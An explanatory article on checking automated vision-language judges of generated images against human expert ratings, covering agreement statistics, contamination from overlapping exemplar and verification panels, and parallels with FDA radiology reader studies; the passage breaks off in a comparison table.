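# Checking automated judges of generated images against human experts: separate panels for building examples and for verification

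## How an automated judge of generated images is checked against people

A text-to-image system turns a written prompt into a picture. Comparing several such systems means scoring thousands of pictures, more than people can look at with care, so a second model, called an automated judge, now does most of the scoring. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text. It either gives a picture a score or answers questions about it. Before relying on those scores, researchers need to know whether they resemble the scores people would give. To check this, they use meta-evaluation, in which human raters and the judge score the same pictures and a statistic measures how closely the two agree.

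### Why vision-language models took over the scoring

The older scores came from fixed formulas. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of a large batch of generated images lie from those of a batch of real ones. The Inception Score is higher when the images in a batch are both recognisable and varied. The CLIP score applies to a single picture. A neural network turns the prompt and the picture into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists match. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Visual Generation in the New Era*, still value such formulas as first filters that are reproducible and take little compute. But each formula measures only what it was designed to measure. A generator with an excellent FID may still miscount objects or garble every word on a poster, and the CLIP score of a drawn molecule doesn't show whether the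 bonds are chemically possible.

A vision-language model can answer those questions directly. It receives the prompt, the picture and a question, such as how many panels there are or whether the caption has a spelling mistake. If the question calls for a score from 1 to 5, the model computes a probability for each of the five digits and outputs one digit. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that puts nearly all its probability on 4 and a model that spreads it over 3, 4 and 5 can both output a 4, and the user cannot tell them apart.

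These judges also make mistakes that the formulas never made. They report things that are not in the picture, and Wu and colleagues say they are systematically biased toward AI-generated content. They also tend to fail where image generators fail, such as on rare Chinese characters. The developers of one image model, LongCat-Image, stopped using vision-language judges to test these characters and went back to a text-recognition program.

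An automated judge has to be checked against human ratings, not just against a second model, since two models may agree because they share an error. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) describes judges that are consistent with one another but share a criterion that human raters do not apply. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, has two automated judges and no human ratings yet, so it presents its scores only as "internally consistent estimates".

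### Yes-or-no checks and ratings on a scale

What to ask people depends on the kind of question the judge answers. One task in *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and models write prompts for image generators, calls for a four-panel comic about a morning routine. The judge checks the finished picture objectively, answering each of 21 checklist items, such as "The alarm clock is red," with a 1 or a 0.

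The judge also rates the picture's composition from 1 to 5. In the scoring guide, 1 means the picture is cluttered and has no focal point, 3 means the arrangement is functional but lacks depth, and 5 means the picture has layering and lines that lead the eye. The rating is subjective, even though the guide describes every step of the scale.

When two experts disagree about the alarm clock, one of them has probably overlooked something. They will usually agree on a single answer after a second look, and the judge can be checked against it. But when one expert gives the composition a 3 and the other a 4, both may have looked carefully, and neither is necessarily wrong. Researchers then commonly average several people's scores and use the average as the reference, even though it may be a score that no rater gave.

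The boundary between the two categories is less clear than their names suggest. One item on the same comic checklist is whether the character in the second panel is "groggily sitting up", and judging grogginess is much more like judging composition than checking the colour of a clock.

### Who does what in a validation

A full validation has four roles. Task writers write the prompts or briefs. Where there are objective checks, they usually write the checklist too, and so decide what counts as a correct image. The exemplar panel chooses and scores the exemplars, which are prompts or images given to the judge with their human scores to show it how to score. The judge then scores new material. The verification panel rates the verification set, which is the prompts and images researchers use to compare the judge with people.

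*AtelierEval* had three experts build the exemplars for its judge and three others check the judge. Using the same few experts for both panels is tempting because experts are scarce and expensive. Many judges work from written instructions alone and have no exemplar panel.

The reason for such care is contamination, meaning any route by which information about the verification ratings reaches the judge. There are five routes to watch:

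- The same people may sit on both panels, so that the judge picks up from the exemplars the scoring habits of the very raters who will test it.
- The same items may turn up in both places, as when a picture from the verification set, or a near copy of it, is also an exemplar.
- Developers may tune the judge on the verification set, for instance by trying several models there and keeping the one that agrees best with the raters, which is how *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) arrived at its judge.
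- Raters may see the judge's output before giving their own answer, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) documents how people's labels move toward a model's suggestions.
- One model family may fill several roles, such as producing the material and then scoring it, which opens the way to the favouritism toward related models that *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes.

No single precaution covers all of these. Recruiting a second panel separates the people who build the examples from those who verify the judge, but it doesn't prevent the same picture from being used in both stages. To guard against tuning, developers need a set of ratings that they don't use until the judge is final, and raters must not see the judge's scores. A shared model family is harder to eliminate. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), an image benchmark with Gemini as its main judge, includes a second scoring by GPT-5.4 to test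 for this. However, GPT-5.4 used checklists that Gemini had written, so the check replaced Gemini as the judge but not as the checklist writer.

### Measures for scores on a scale

Suppose people have given four pictures the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. Three invented judges score the same pictures:

| Judge | Its scores | Mean absolute error | Within-1 accuracy | Bias | Spearman correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
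|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 100% | +1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 75% | +0.5 | undefined | 0.05 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, regardless of which is higher. Judge C misses by 2, 1, 0 and 1 points on the four pictures, so its mean absolute error is 1. All three judges have the same mean absolute error, even though they are not equally good.

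Within-1 accuracy is the share of items on which the two scores differ by at most one point. On a five-point scale, this measure is easy to score well on. Two raters who picked scores uniformly at random would land within one point of each other 52% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point on every picture that people rated 3, 4 or 5.

*ImagenWorld* (2026) and other benchmarks use "bias" to mean the average of the judge's score minus the human score, with the sign kept. A positive bias means the judge scores images higher than people do on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as Judge B's do, so a bias of zero does not mean that the scores are right.

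The Spearman correlation drops the scores and keeps only the order. It ranks the pictures once by the human scores and once by the judge's, then measures how well the two rankings match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a picture's two ranks and n is the number of pictures. Judge A ranks the pictures exactly as people do, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1, although A's score is one point too high on every single picture. Judge B swaps the first two pictures and the last two. Each d is then 1 in size, the squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Judge C produces no order at all, so the correlation has no value. In practice a five-point scale yields ties everywhere; tied pictures share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the statistician computes an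 ordinary (Pearson) correlation on those ranks.

A closely related measure, associated with the statistician Maurice Kendall, is based on how many pairs of pictures the judge and the people put in the same order. Four pictures make six pairs. Judge B puts four of them in the same order as the people, a pairwise accuracy of 67%.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish between correlation, which measures how well a judge ranks images, and accuracy and mean absolute error, which measure how well it scores them. Which matters depends on the use. Judge A would be adequate for ranking image generators, provided it overrates them all equally. It would work poorly for a publisher who accepts only pictures rated 4 or higher, because it would let through the picture that people gave a 3.

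When the human reference is an average, some of the mean error of a judge that can output only whole numbers comes from rounding. For example, ratings of 3, 4 and 4 average 3.67, so the judge's closest possible score, 4, is still off by 0.33.

### Measures that allow for chance

The percentage of items on which two raters agree is the obvious measure for yes-or-no checks, but it can be high even when neither rater looks at the images. Suppose each rater says "pass" 90% of the time, independently of the other and of what is in the image. Both say "pass" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "fail" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% of items.

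Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains the chance term as how often two unfair coins would match, each weighted to one rater's rate of saying "pass". For the two inattentive raters, p_o and p_e are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. If the two raters had each said "pass" half the time and still agreed on 82% of items, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

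It also helps to measure agreement on the rarer answer separately. Each inattentive rater marks 10% of items as "fail", but both mark the same item "fail" only 1% of the time, so their agreement on failures is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. Vanbelle and colleagues call this the proportion of specific agreement. It equals the F1 score that benchmark papers often report beside accuracy, with "fail" as the positive class.

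A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items belong in one category, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats as a paradox. If two careful raters check 100 pictures that all correctly show a red alarm clock, and each wrongly fails a different three, each rater is right 97% of the time and they agree on 94 pictures, yet kappa is −0.03. Kappa estimates chance agreement only from how often each rater says "pass", so, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains, it doesn't account for raters correctly recognising that most items pass. A kappa near zero may therefore come from guessing or from a set of pictures that nearly all belong in one category, and a reader needs the pass rate to know which.

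On a 1 to 5 scale, plain kappa also has the drawback of treating ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more, and *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography*, a stroke-imaging study, recommends it for any scale with more than two grades. The common quadratic weights penalize a two-point gap four times as heavily as a one-point gap.

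Cohen's kappa handles two raters who have both rated everything. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, which makes it the usual choice for a panel. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give the formula as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if ratings were unrelated to the items. The measure of disagreement depends on the type of data. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the squared difference, and for ordered grades, it depends on how many ratings fall between the two grades.

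Judge A's scores illustrate the calculation for numerical scores. A rates every picture 1 point higher than the people do, so D_o, the average squared difference, is 1. The eight pooled scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and two drawn at random have an average squared difference of 3.43, which is D_e. The constant extra point doesn't affect Spearman's correlation, but it lowers alpha from 1 to 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71. Judge C's constant score of 3 gives a D_o of 1.5 and a D_e of 1.57, so its alpha is barely above zero.

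By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. These thresholds are rough. If one rater gives four pictures 4, 4, 5, 5 and another gives them 4, 5, 4, 5, their scores never differ by more than a point, but alpha is only about 0.13 because randomly paired scores would also differ very little. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture*, a study of human movement, warns against relying on the thresholds when ratings fall into a few categories, and reports exact and within-one agreement alongside alpha. Reporting all three is also useful for image ratings, since generators now produce many pictures that earn a 4 or a 5.

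None of these measures has an established threshold above which a judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether an F1 score of 0.6 is enough. They add that kappa-type statistics measure agreement within a group, whereas the question is how the model compares with the group. Interpreting a judge's correlation with the verification panel requires a human baseline, which is how well one human rater typically correlates with the others. A correlation of 0.7 is disappointing if the baseline is 0.9, but as good as can reasonably be expected if the baseline is also 0.7.

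## When the same people supply the examples and the test

Hiring a second panel of experts makes sense only if a model can learn something about particular people that helps it when those people test it. The most direct experiment on this used language tasks, not images. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used datasets of questions written by paid crowdworkers. They compared a model's performance on new questions from writers whose work it had trained on with its performance on questions from other writers.

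### The experiment on question writers

The three datasets were MNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, each writer received a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The model has to identify how the two sentences are related. The other two datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, based on scientific facts in OpenBookQA and everyday knowledge in CommonsenseQA. A small number of people wrote most of each dataset, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

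The researchers trained BERT-base, a standard language model at the time, on each dataset. Then they trained it again with a code identifying its writer added to each example. The code should be useless, since a question has the same right answer whoever wrote it. But accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Change on groups of unseen writers |
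|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Models don't normally get a code identifying the writer, but they can often identify the writer from the text. When the researchers trained BERT to do so, it identified the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, and the most productive OpenBookQA writer with an F1 of 0.8. On MNLI the scores stayed below 0.5.

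The last column of the table comes from the test on unseen writers. The researchers put all the examples by five less productive writers into the test set, trained on everyone else's examples, and compared the accuracy with that of a random split of the same size. They did this for five such groups per dataset. Accuracy fell for all five groups on OpenBookQA and for five of the ten groups across the other two datasets.

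A drop could mean that the model had relied on familiar writers, or that the new writers' questions were harder. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues took the five most productive writers one at a time. They started with none of the writer's examples in the training set, then moved 10%, 20% and 30% of them from the test set to the training set, removing other training examples to keep its size the same. If the writer's questions were just harder, such a small change should have little effect on accuracy. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers, which suggests what the researchers call annotator bias. On MNLI it barely changed, so the differences there probably reflect difficulty. The researchers suggest that MNLI was less prone to this bias because it is larger and the work was divided more evenly among its writers.

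This test doesn't separate a person's way of writing from their favourite topics, and a prolific writer may well return to the same topics. Either way, the benchmark score overstates how well a model will do on questions from new people. Geva and colleagues advise dataset builders to check performance on new annotators while they are still collecting data, and to keep the training set's annotators out of the test set.

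### What later work adds

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites the experiment as evidence that annotators have stable individual biases. It also cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That inconsistency limits the problem somewhat, because a habit the model learns from an annotator's examples won't reliably match that annotator's test answers if the annotator doesn't follow it consistently.

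The effect can also be small. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes a classifier that detects signs of anxiety in posts. It reached an F1 of 89.3% when no author appeared in both the training and the test data, and about 90%, or 0.7 points more, with a random split that allowed this overlap. Neither this result nor the OpenBookQA result could have been predicted from the other, so the size of the effect has to be measured on the task in question.

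*Beyond Demographics* (2025) is closer to image rating because its annotators judged existing texts. The task is to predict how an individual will perceive a text, and the paper splits the data in two ways. The "instance split" tests on new texts, though the annotators may be familiar, while the "annotator split" tests on new annotators, though the texts may be familiar. Developers who shuffle a dataset and set aside 20% of it get an instance split. This prevents a model from scoring well by remembering items, but the model can still use what it has learned about the annotators.

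### From written questions to scores

Much of Geva's result depends on people having written the examples. A writer leaves traces in a question, and the model sees that question at test time. A rater only adds a score to an image that a generator made, and the judge never sees that score during the test, so it cannot identify the rater the way BERT identified a writer. The result applies more directly to the prompts and checklists of an image benchmark, which experts do write.

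Scores can still pass on the tastes of the people who gave them in another way. Suppose the three members of an exemplar panel all like muted colours a little more than most people do. They will score exemplars with muted colours slightly higher, and a judge that learns from those exemplars will do the same. If the same three people then rate the verification set, their preference will also affect the reference scores. The judge will agree with them partly because it has learned what makes a good picture and partly because it has learned what these three people like, and the correlation between its scores and theirs can't separate the two.

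### How much agreement the overlap adds

A simple model shows how large this effect can get. It divides one person's rating of one picture into three parts:

- shared merit, which is how good the picture is in the eyes of the whole population of raters, on average
- private taste, which is how far this person's stable opinion of the picture departs from that average
- noise, which would come out differently if the person rated the picture again.

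Let S, P and E be the variances of these parts across pictures, scaled to add up to 1. A rater's overall strictness doesn't affect the result, because shifting all of a rater's scores by the same amount doesn't change a correlation.

Averaging the ratings of a panel of n people leaves the variance of shared merit at S, because shared merit is the same for all of them. Private tastes and noise partly cancel out, so their variances shrink to P/n and E/n. The panel's average therefore has a variance of S + (P + E)/n.

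An ideal judge learns the exemplar panel's average standard perfectly and without the noise. Its scores have a variance of S + P/n. If the same panel rates new pictures, the judge's scores and the panel's have both the shared merit and the panel's average taste in common. Dividing that common variance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r(same panel) = √[(S + P/n) / (S + (P + E)/n)].

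If a new panel of the same size rates those pictures, only the shared merit is in common, and the correlation is lower:

r(new panel) = r(same panel) × S / (S + P/n).

Suppose S = 0.5, P = 0.3 and E = 0.2, and the judge has perfectly learned the stable opinions of the panel that supplied its examples. With panels of three, the judge's correlation with that same panel is √(0.600/0.667) = 0.95, and its correlation with a new panel is 0.95 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.79. With panels of thirty, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.97.

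The overlap can even make the worse judge score higher. Suppose a second judge has learned shared merit exactly and nobody's private taste. It would correlate at 0.87 with any panel of three. The first judge correlates at 0.95 with the exemplar panel but only 0.79 with a panel of new people. Developers who use the exemplar panel's ratings to choose between the two will pick the first judge, even though it agrees less with everyone else.

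Partial overlap has a partial effect. If one of the three verifiers also sat on the exemplar panel, the correlation is 0.84, and if two did, it is 0.90. If all the verifiers come from the exemplar panel, the overlap multiplies the correlation by

1 + P/(nS),

where n is the size of the exemplar panel. So the overlap matters most when few people built the examples and when tastes differ widely. The panels of three in *AtelierEval* are about as small as panels get, so there was good reason to keep them apart.

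### Measured shares of private taste

The values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are assumptions. To replace them with measured values, researchers need people who have rated the same pictures twice. In the model, the correlation between two different people's ratings is S, and the correlation between one person's first and second ratings is S + P. The remainder, 1 − (S + P), is noise.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports both correlations for photographs of faces. For how dominant a face looks, two raters correlate at 0.37 on average, and a rater correlates with their own earlier ratings at 0.62. That makes S = 0.37, P = 0.25 and E = 0.38. For gender, the two correlations are 0.79 and 0.87, so private taste (P) accounts for only 0.08. These judgements resemble the subjective and objective questions in image benchmarks, and, as one would expect, private taste matters more for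 the subjective one.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), a reanalysis of ten public datasets, also includes a further set of ratings in which 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, gave artworks an overall aesthetic score. People's ratings correlated at about 0.60 with their own repeat ratings, and at 0.48 with the average rating from a group that didn't include them, which had roughly eleven ratings per artwork. The model reproduces the 0.48 with S at about 0.28, which leaves 0.32 for private taste and 0.40 for noise. Higashi doesn't report this breakdown, and the repeat ratings cover only twelve artworks per person, so these estimates are rough.

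Putting the measured shares into the formulas gives these correlations for an ideal judge:

| Rating | S | P | E | Same panel of 3 | New panel of 3 | Same panel of 30 | New panel of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed values | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gender of a face | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Dominance of a face | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
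| Aesthetic score of an artwork | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The gap is wider for artworks and a panel of three than under the assumed values. A judge could score 0.86 against the people who supplied its examples and 0.62 against three other, equally competent people. The choice of panel hardly matters for judging the gender of a face, and probably also for most simple checks, such as whether an alarm clock is red.

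Other studies give similar results, though the figures vary a good deal. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* quotes earlier figures for how well one person's ratings of still images correlate with the average of the other raters: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. If there are many other raters, S is the square of that correlation, so shared merit would make up 72% of the variance for faces and only 10% for artworks. A twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, also found that people agree least about abstract images, but its participants agreed more about scenes than about faces, the reverse of the order above.

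Studies without repeat ratings can't separate taste (P) from noise (E). Higashi reports how much of the variance remained after each rater's average and each picture's average were removed: 62% in a large set of artwork ratings, 46% and 49% in two sets of photograph ratings, and 47% in a set of face ratings. These percentages include both P and E.

The private share can also differ between groups of people who rate the same pictures. Higashi compared the 129 students with an earlier group of 553 people who had rated the same artworks. Personal differences were much larger in the earlier group, where 28% of the raters fell on the opposite side from the majority on the main dimension of taste, which runs from figurative to abstract art. Such reversals were much rarer among the students. Having fewer raters or fewer ratings did not explain the difference. Benchmark builders therefore have to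 measure P on their own panel rather than take it from another study.

Instructions also affect ratings. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, half of the participants rated how much they liked a picture, and the other half rated how much other people would like it. The second question was meant to make people set their own taste aside, but it had a weaker effect for abstract art than for faces. A scoring guide based on professional standards rather than personal preference may work in a similar way, and may also work least well where tastes differ most.

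There is much less evidence on generated images. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a subset of images again after six months. The two rounds agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, and most of the differences were a single step on the scale. If that kappa is read as a correlation, nearly half of the variation in this person's ratings is noise. Some of it is not random, though. After examining the images whose scores had changed, the researchers concluded that the annotator's sensitivity to representational errors had shifted. Even the same panel can therefore judge slightly differently over time.

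### How much taste a real judge picks up

The formulas assume a judge that learns the panel's taste completely, so they give an upper limit on the inflation. Real judges learn less, and two of the image studies give an idea of how much less.

Higashi trained a model to predict individual people's ratings from a few of their earlier ones. For the attractiveness of faces, 20 ratings from a person raised the correlation with that person's other ratings from 0.59 to 0.62. In the larger set of artworks, 20 ratings raised it by 0.09 and 100 ratings by 0.12. For photographs, 100 ratings produced a clear gain but 20 did not. The improvement carried over to artworks and photographs that the person had not rated, like the images in a verification set. However, Higashi's model was built for this task and trained on many other people's ratings. A vision-language model that sees a handful of examples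 in its prompt may learn much less.

The same work measured how much better a prediction of a person's ratings looks when the group average used to make it includes that person's own ratings. The inflation was about 0.03.

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating Geva's experiment with pictures. Five people had rated 477 paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them. The researchers trained a neural network on 140 paintings, using either one person's ratings or the average of the other four people's, and tested it on that one person's ratings of 99 other paintings. Training on the same person's ratings gave a higher correlation in three of the four comparisons, which were beauty of abstract paintings (0.40 against 0.36), liking for abstract paintings (0.27 against 0.20) and liking for representational paintings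 (0.26 against 0.24). It gave a lower correlation for the beauty of representational paintings (0.34 against 0.39).

These gaps are far smaller than the formulas allow, partly because, as Bethi and colleagues say, 140 noisy ratings are too few to learn one person's taste well. The comparison also favours the other raters, because the average of four people's scores is less noisy than one person's scores and so makes better training data. That may explain the reversal. Training on one other person instead of four would have shown more clearly how much familiarity with a rater helps.

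So for a judge with a few examples, the inflation is probably well below the limit. The limit matters more when developers train a judge on tens of thousands of labels from a fixed group of people.

### What a new panel still has in common with the old one

In the model, S covers everything the population of raters agrees on, including conventions that outsiders don't share. If a benchmark's designers recruit both panels from the same art school, a taste that the school teaches counts as merit. Separate or larger panels won't reveal it, since averaging removes only what differs within the group.

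If S stays at 0.5 but 0.1 of it is taste peculiar to the community, an ideal judge that learned from thirty members still correlates at 0.97 with thirty other members. Its correlation with thirty people from a community that has its own, unrelated taste of the same strength is only 0.78, about as low as the correlation for two separate panels of three within one community.

High agreement between large groups does not rule out a bias that both groups share. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of beauty ratings of photographs, the researchers repeatedly divided the participants into two random halves, and the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.976. Individual participants' ratings correlated at only 0.40. Both figures fit the model if each half has around 60 raters. The 0.976 means that another sample from the same population would produce nearly the same averages,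 but it doesn't show whether a different population would.

It is harder to say which communities matter. Xu and Jurgens find that group identity affects how people label socially charged texts, such as possible hate speech, but doesn't consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. Higashi's model captured people's preferences well, but their age and sex could hardly be inferred from it. A panel of mixed ages and nationalities may therefore still have uniform tastes. Professional training is the more obvious concern for expert panels. *Warm, lively, rough?* compares art history students with psychology students, who knew far less about art, but its measure of private taste has no usable confidence intervals, so the comparison between the groups is only descriptive.

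### Two judges trained on expert labels

Some developers go beyond exemplars and train a judge on many expert scores. The experts who supply those scores then have the same role as an exemplar panel, on a much larger scale. Two such judges of generated images reportedly agree closely with experts. For both, it matters whether the developers tested the judge against different experts or only on different images.

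For *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained their judge on more than 130,000 prompt-image pairs. They recruited 80 annotators with degrees from art academies and assigned them to the pairs at random. At least three annotators scored each pair without knowing which generator had made the image, then reviewed one another's scores. The scoring system had 56 detailed criteria. They scored each criterion 0 for a clear defect, 1 for a pass or 2 for excellence.

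For the verification, "senior expert reviewers" rated a held-out set from 1 to 10 in five areas, such as aesthetics and fidelity to the real world. The test items were therefore separate from the examples, but it is unclear whether different people handled them. Li and colleagues don't state whether the senior reviewers were among the 80, and the appendix with the human scores calls the raters only "professional annotators".

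Even complete overlap between the two panels would inflate the correlation only slightly through private taste. With 80 people behind the training labels and the shares estimated for artworks, it would multiply the correlation by 1 + 0.32/(80 × 0.28), or about 1.014. This assumes that the 80 did similar amounts of work. If a handful of them supplied most of the labels, as happened with the question writers, the effective n would be much smaller and the multiplier larger. Community taste is the bigger concern, since senior reviewers may well have had the same kind of training as the annotators.

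The headline result also differs from the quantity in the model. It is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of 18 image generators and the human ranking, which was 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. These rankings average over many images, so a reviewer's odd opinion of a single picture has little effect. A consistent preference for a certain look can still change the rankings, because it helps a generator with that look on every prompt. Even with a correlation of 0.92 for Chinese prompts, the judge placed two versions of the generator FLUX 2 four positions higher than the reviewers did, and Qwen Image 2512 four positions lower.

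The second judge, SynJudge, scores answers that combine text and an image. What was kept separate is easier to establish in this case. In *A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one panel of ten experts score all 48,000 question-and-answer pairs from 0 to 5 on four criteria: completeness of the text, completeness of the image, image quality, and how well the text and image work together. The researchers then used 38,400 pairs for training and 9,600 for testing, so the same panel supplied the scores for both sets.

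With ten people, the overlap could multiply a correlation by up to 1.11 using the artwork shares, or 1.06 using the assumed shares. Those figures hold for averages of independent scores, whereas here several experts scored each pair and had to discuss any disagreement until they settled on one score. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also produce shared rules, such as how many points to deduct for a missing object, which then affect both the training and the test scores. In the model, such rules behave like private taste that doesn't shrink as the panel grows.

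Using the same panel for training and testing affects the main comparison in the paper. SynJudge came within one point of the panel's score 95.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for QwenVL, the vision-language model it was built on, without the training, and 86.5% for GPT-4o. Only SynJudge was trained on this panel's scores. Its lead of about eight percentage points over QwenVL combines better judgement with familiarity with the panel, and the experiment can't separate the two. The typical error doesn't help separate them either, because it wasn't larger on the more subjective criteria. It was greatest for image completeness, at 0.72 points, and slightly lower for image quality, at 0.68.

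Feng and colleagues also used the 9,600 test pairs to choose between two trained candidates, which is tuning on the verification set. This does little harm because there were only two candidates, the one they rejected scored 94.5%, and with so many pairs chance has little influence on which scores higher.

It would take little work to check the effect of using the same experts for the training examples and the test. A few experts from outside the panel could score several hundred of the 9,600 test pairs, using the same written criteria but without having joined the panel's discussions. If SynJudge still led the untrained QwenVL by about eight points on their scores, the training had taught it to judge more generally. Any drop in that lead would be an estimate of how much of it came from learning how the ten panel members score.

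## Radiology device studies: separate panels and limits on reusing test data

Medical regulators have written rules for a similar problem. When a company wants to sell software that marks possible tumours or polyps on scans, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects a study showing that doctors interpret scans better with it than without it. Scoring their answers requires knowing which patients have the disease, and other doctors often determine this. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for these studies, covers who should fill each role and when a company may reuse the same scans for testing.

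The guidance is not legally binding. Its "should" statements are recommendations, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the regulations. But the regulation for one main class of this software legally requires its makers to show that it improves doctors' performance. A company that ignores the recommendations must therefore convince the FDA in some other way, which can be difficult. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, describes the agency's refusal in April 2026 to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review. For one product type, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results.

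The first version dates from 2012, and the FDA lists the September 2022 version as final. A broader guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency plans to finalize it in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### Readers and truthers

Readers are the clinicians who interpret the test cases with and without the software. Usually several readers interpret the same cases. If the software is meant as a second look, readers first give their own answer, then see the software's marks and may revise it. If doctors will see the marks throughout, each reader interprets the cases in two sessions at least four weeks apart, to limit the effect of memory.

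Other clinicians, whom the FDA calls truthers, decide whether a disease is present and, where relevant, its location and extent. The study scores the readers against these decisions, which form the reference standard. A study doesn't need truthers if a biopsy, laboratory test or follow-up examination supplies the reference.

The FDA recommends that truthers not also serve as readers in the main study. It gives no reason in that passage, but a simple calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose every clinician is right on 80% of cases, independently of the others, and the majority vote of three truthers is the reference. A reader from outside the panel will agree with the reference on about 74% of cases, while an equally skilled truther who also serves as a reader, and gives the same answers both times, will agree with it on 84%. The truther's score is too high because their own vote helped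 set the reference, and the outsider's is too low because the majority is wrong on about 10% of cases.

The overlap could also hide a benefit of the software. If a truther's mistaken vote decided a case and the software later leads the same person to the right answer, the study counts the correction as an error.

### Describing the panel and its uncertainty

When truthers set the reference, the FDA asks the company to report how many there were, their qualifications and experience, the instructions they received, the patient information they had, and any criteria they used. The company should also explain how it combined their opinions and dealt with disagreements.

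How a panel combines its experts' opinions can change the reference considerably. Suppose each of three truthers independently sees disease in 10% of healthy patients. If one positive opinion is enough, the panel will wrongly label 27% of healthy patients as ill. If a majority is required, it will mislabel about 3%. Readers can't tell these panels apart if a report mentions only "three experts". They have the same problem with an image benchmark that doesn't say whether its experts averaged their scores or discussed them until they agreed.

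The FDA also recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among readers, cases and, when appropriate, truthers. An interval based only on the cases shows how much the result might change with other patients, but it treats the reference labels as fixed, when other truthers would have labeled some cases differently. Similarly, resampling the pictures but not the raters when testing an image judge gives an interval for agreement with those three experts, which will usually be too narrow for agreement with experts in general.

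A wider interval doesn't correct a reference that is consistently wrong in one direction. The guidance's appendix lists this as imperfect reference standard bias and gives the example of patients who initially test negative and are never followed up. It also warns against analysing only the patients whose true condition is known. Image benchmarks run a similar risk when they discard pictures on which the experts disagree, because the remaining pictures are probably easier and make the judge look better.

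### How far the comparison goes

The roles in the two kinds of study correspond roughly as follows:

| Radiology study | Validation of an image judge |
|---|---|
| Annotators of the training scans | Exemplar panel |
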